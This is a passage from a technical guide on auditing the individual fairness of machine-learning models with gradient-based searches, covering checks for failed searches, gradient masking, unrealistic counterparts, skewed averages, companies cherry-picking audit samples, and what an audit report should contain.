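A working search could not produce the first column of results. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, and at 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other.

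In a fairness audit, a loss that rounds to zero makes the ratio 0/0. If the software adds a tiny constant to both losses to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio becomes exactly 1, and the model appears perfectly fair to the people it is surest about. More precise arithmetic would define the ratio, but the search would still barely move. With these scores and a weight of 2 on a free feature, the ratio wouldn't change much until the flow time reached about $10^{42}$.

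Much milder overconfidence also affects the ratio. The applicant at 0.73 in the earlier calculation had a ratio of 52 at a flow time of 5. Multiplying all the model's scores by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but lowers her ratio to 1.10. For people closer to the cutoff, the ratio can rise. An auditor who suspects overconfidence can search on the score difference instead, then compute the ratio from the model's real loss. This search finds different counterparts, so it is a diagnostic and shouldn't replace the planned test without disclosure.

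### Testing the search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways a gradient search can fail and give a measurable sign of each. They used these signs to repair published evaluations of defences. One defence had been tested with only 10 steps, and its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when they used 100. Another had a very jagged loss, and its robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9% after they averaged the gradients, took more steps and fixed an error in the attack code.

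The table adapts their approach to the gradient flow and adds some checks specific to it.

| What the auditor sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many ratios of exactly 1 | Zero gradients, or a model that ignores every feature free to move | Measure the gradient at the original record |
| Large changes in loss after tiny, random changes in input | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average the gradient over nearby points |
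| A ratio still climbing at the last step | A short flow | Plot the ratio against flow time |
| A fall in the penalised loss | Steps too large, or a coding error | Halve the step size |
| Little rise in loss even with no penalty | A broken search | Change the loss used for the search |
| A better result without gradients | Masking or a minor peak | Restart from other points |

The auditor first checks that the gradient is right by moving the input a short way along it and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted one. For the applicant at 0.80 under the logistic model with weights of 1 and 2, the gradient has length 0.447, so a move of 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.0045.

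*DRIFT* (2025) runs this check on an image defence along ten random directions per image, and finds mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. Random directions are a poor choice for images. For an image with 150,000 values, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/390 of the gradient's length. The median gradient length was 1.67, so the typical slope is about 0.004. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes. Moving along the gradient avoids this problem because the slope in that direction equals the gradient's full length.

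When halving the step size, the auditor has to double the number of steps to keep the flow time the same. Euler's error is roughly proportional to the step size, so the change between the two runs is an estimate of the error left in the second. In the earlier example with a weight of 2 and a flow time of 1, going from steps of 0.01 to 0.005 moves the ratio from 3.608 to 3.622. The remaining error should therefore be about 0.014. The exact ratio is 3.635, so the actual error is 0.013.

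Plotting the ratio against $\lambda$ helps to show which directions the model is sensitive to. Under the projection metric, increasing $\lambda$ reduces movement outside the sensitive subspace and requires smaller steps. If the ratio stays high as $\lambda$ grows, the model is responding to movement within the sensitive subspace, which the metric doesn't penalize. If the ratio drops to nearly 1, the earlier high ratio came from ordinary sensitivity to features that the metric counts as relevant.

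When a model passes, the most useful check is to set $\lambda$ to zero, because this distinguishes a fair model from a search that failed. The search can then change every feature freely, so the loss should rise for nearly everyone, however fair the model is. Pintor and colleagues use the equivalent check for images, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image. The attack failed on some test images for all six of the robust classifiers they took from recent papers, and they conclude that those evaluations were unreliable too.

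*Keep It Real* (2025) argues that if a model fails at large budgets, its robustness at small ones is probably genuine. Testing one large budget isn't enough to establish this, because one network in the ballot study had a robust accuracy of 0% at 64/255 but 45% at 255/255.

Restarts have to begin far enough from the original record to reach a different peak. The search for the applicant at 0.95 stopped at a minor peak, and the dip before the higher peak is about one unit away, so random starts within 0.1 of her record would all lead back to the minor peak. Real records with the same label and a small fair distance from hers make better starting points. The penalty should still measure distance from her own record, and the auditor should compare the end points by penalised loss.

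A search without gradients is the best check for masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with one of the defences used in the canary audit, changing only the random seed between runs. The table compares the robust accuracy of two of these classifiers. Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that uses only the model's outputs.

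| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step gradient search | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

An auditor who ran only the gradient search would have preferred the second model, which is about half as robust as the first. This result was typical, since 7 of 10 runs at these settings had a gap of at least 8 points between the first two rows.

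Li and colleagues also recommend measuring convergence by the largest further rise in loss that the gradient at the end point predicts within the budget. A low value is meant to show that the search has finished, but a model whose gradient is completely masked also gets a perfect score, because the measure is zero whenever the gradient is zero. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the length of the gradient at the start of the search.

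A gradient-free search often takes little compute in a fairness audit. With two free directions, as in the Adult study, the auditor can try a grid from −4 to 4 standard deviations in each direction, in steps of 0.2. That takes 1,681 queries per person, which is practical for a sample of a hundred people.

An auditor can also test the whole procedure by adding a known dependence on the sensitive direction to the model's score, large enough that the test should reject the model, and rerunning the audit. If the altered model passes, the original pass is very weak evidence that the model had no such dependence.

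These checks cannot prove that a stronger search would find no adversarial counterparts, and Pintor and colleagues give the same warning about their own indicators. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no single procedure yet handles masking in every setting.

### When the counterpart describes nobody

A rejection can be wrong because the search moved far outside the range of the data. Suppose the free feature is weekly working hours, with a standard deviation of 12. The move of 8.6 standard deviations in the earlier example would take somebody from a 40-hour week to −63 hours. The loss is high at that point, but no real applicant could work negative hours.

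Castiglione and colleagues raise this objection to adversarial tests. They also warn of instability, but the gradient flow was very stable in their own benchmark.

How much it matters that a counterpart is unrealistic depends on the model. A logistic regression applies the same weights to every input, so even an absurd counterpart reveals a real dependence, though it exaggerates the effect. A neural network can behave very differently outside its training data, where no examples constrained it, so a high ratio there may be unrelated to how it treats actual applicants.

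The easiest way to prevent impossible values is to set bounds on each feature. The auditor clips the input back into range after every step, so hours can't go below zero. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) also got impossible values when they altered records by gradient descent, such as ages of −1 and 1.002. They fixed this by moving each variable to the nearest value that occurs in the dataset. Because this method treats the variables separately, it could still produce a record that lists someone as both a husband and never married.

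A density check covers the whole record. The auditor measures how far each counterpart is from its nearest real record, in ordinary units, and compares this with the usual distance between real records. Members of a small minority may have few close neighbours, so a strict cutoff could throw out the cases that the audit is meant to find.

A shorter flow also keeps counterparts closer to the data, but it reduces power. Xu and Zhu suggest using earlier points on the path. An auditor who does this could set a rule in advance that each path stops at the last step before it fails the bounds or the density check. With an exact flow, the ratio at that step is still at least 1. If the reference records for the density check come from separate data, each ratio still depends on only one person in the audit, so the usual interval applies.

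The most thorough option is to search only among realistic inputs. The auditor trains a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a record, and runs the flow on those numbers. The result then depends on the quality of the generator. Castiglione and colleagues warn that generative models may cover only part of the data, and the search can't find unfair treatment in the missing part.

### When a few people carry the average

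A few people with small original losses can also make an average ratio high. In the skewed population from the section on testing, where 1% of people have a ratio of 21.2 and the rest have 1.2, that 1% accounts for half of the amount by which the average exceeds 1.

The most confident predictions can have small ratios because they take longer to move. With a weight of 2 and a flow time of 5, the ratio peaks at about 84 for somebody whose original probability was 0.89, but is only 1.02 for somebody at 0.999.

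The auditor should plot the ratios, report the median, and check how far the average falls without the top 1%. The auditor should also read the records with the highest ratios. If the model's decisions on them stayed the same, the high ratios may mostly reflect tiny starting losses. If the decisions flipped and the people affected have something in common, these outliers may be the most important finding in the audit and should not be deleted.

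### When the audited party chooses the data

The test by Maity and colleagues needs only an ordinary random sample, but the sample must actually be random. Lafargue and colleagues studied a case in which a company hands over a subset of its data chosen to make a biased model look fair, and a supervisory authority checks the subset against the full dataset.

They manipulated the disparate impact ratio, which compares rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule, so a model normally needs a ratio of at least 0.8. One method changes how likely each real record is to enter the sample, while staying as close as possible to the original distribution. Another replaces records one at a time with other real records, each time making the swap that improves the ratio most for the distance moved. The authority ran seven statistical tests for differences between the sample and the full data. The table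 shows the highest ratio among samples that passed all seven.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best with a 10% sample | Best with a 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

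The company could reach the standard undetected on three of the seven datasets, two of which were already fairly close to it. In the fraud data, only about 1% of people have the positive label, so a few changes have a large effect. These figures are the best of many attempts, and they assume that the company knows which tests the authority will run.

The audit value averages one ratio per person, so a company that runs the gradient flow privately can compute everyone's ratio and change the sampling probabilities to lower the average. Lafargue and colleagues say that their approach doesn't extend to individual fairness metrics. That is true of a condition on all pairs of people, such as the Lipschitz condition, but not of this average.

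A company could get a misleadingly good result by drawing several random samples and submitting a favorable one. In the skewed population, a random sample of 400 has a 1.8% chance of including nobody from the 1% with extreme ratios. A company that draws 100 such samples has an 84% chance of getting at least one that misses this group, which it can submit with a result of 1.2. General tests of representativeness would be unlikely to detect the absence of the four such people expected in a sample of 400. With samples of 2,000, the chance of missing the whole group falls to about 1 in 500 million per draw.

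Lafargue and colleagues consider sample size the most effective safeguard. They also recommend that auditors not let the company choose the subset, keep the right to see the full dataset or ask for more samples, and combine several tests of representativeness. Combining tests helps because a sample designed to pass one often fails another.

These safeguards don't help if the full dataset is doctored, or if the company supplies a different model from the one it uses. To check for a different model, the auditor can send some of the original records and counterparts to the live system and see whether it returns the same outputs as the supplied model.

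### What an audit report should state

A reader should be able to rerun the audit from the report alone. It should give:

- **Data:** who drew the records, from what population and how many, and whether any of them also trained the model or the metric.
- **Metric:** the formula, which changes it treats as free, and who chose it or what data it came from.
- **Loss:** the function used for the search and the one used for the result, with any constant added to avoid dividing by zero.
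- **Penalty weight $\lambda$:** the value, and the units of every feature.
- **Step sizes:** the full schedule and the number of steps.
- **Flow time $T$:** the sum of the step sizes, and any bounds or stopping rules.
- **Threshold:** the number, the reason for it, and whether the auditor fixed it before seeing the ratios.
- **Interval:** the average ratio with its confidence interval, the median, the largest ratios, and how many records had an undefined ratio.
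- **Example pairs:** originals beside their counterparts in ordinary units, with both losses, including some chosen at random as well as the worst cases.
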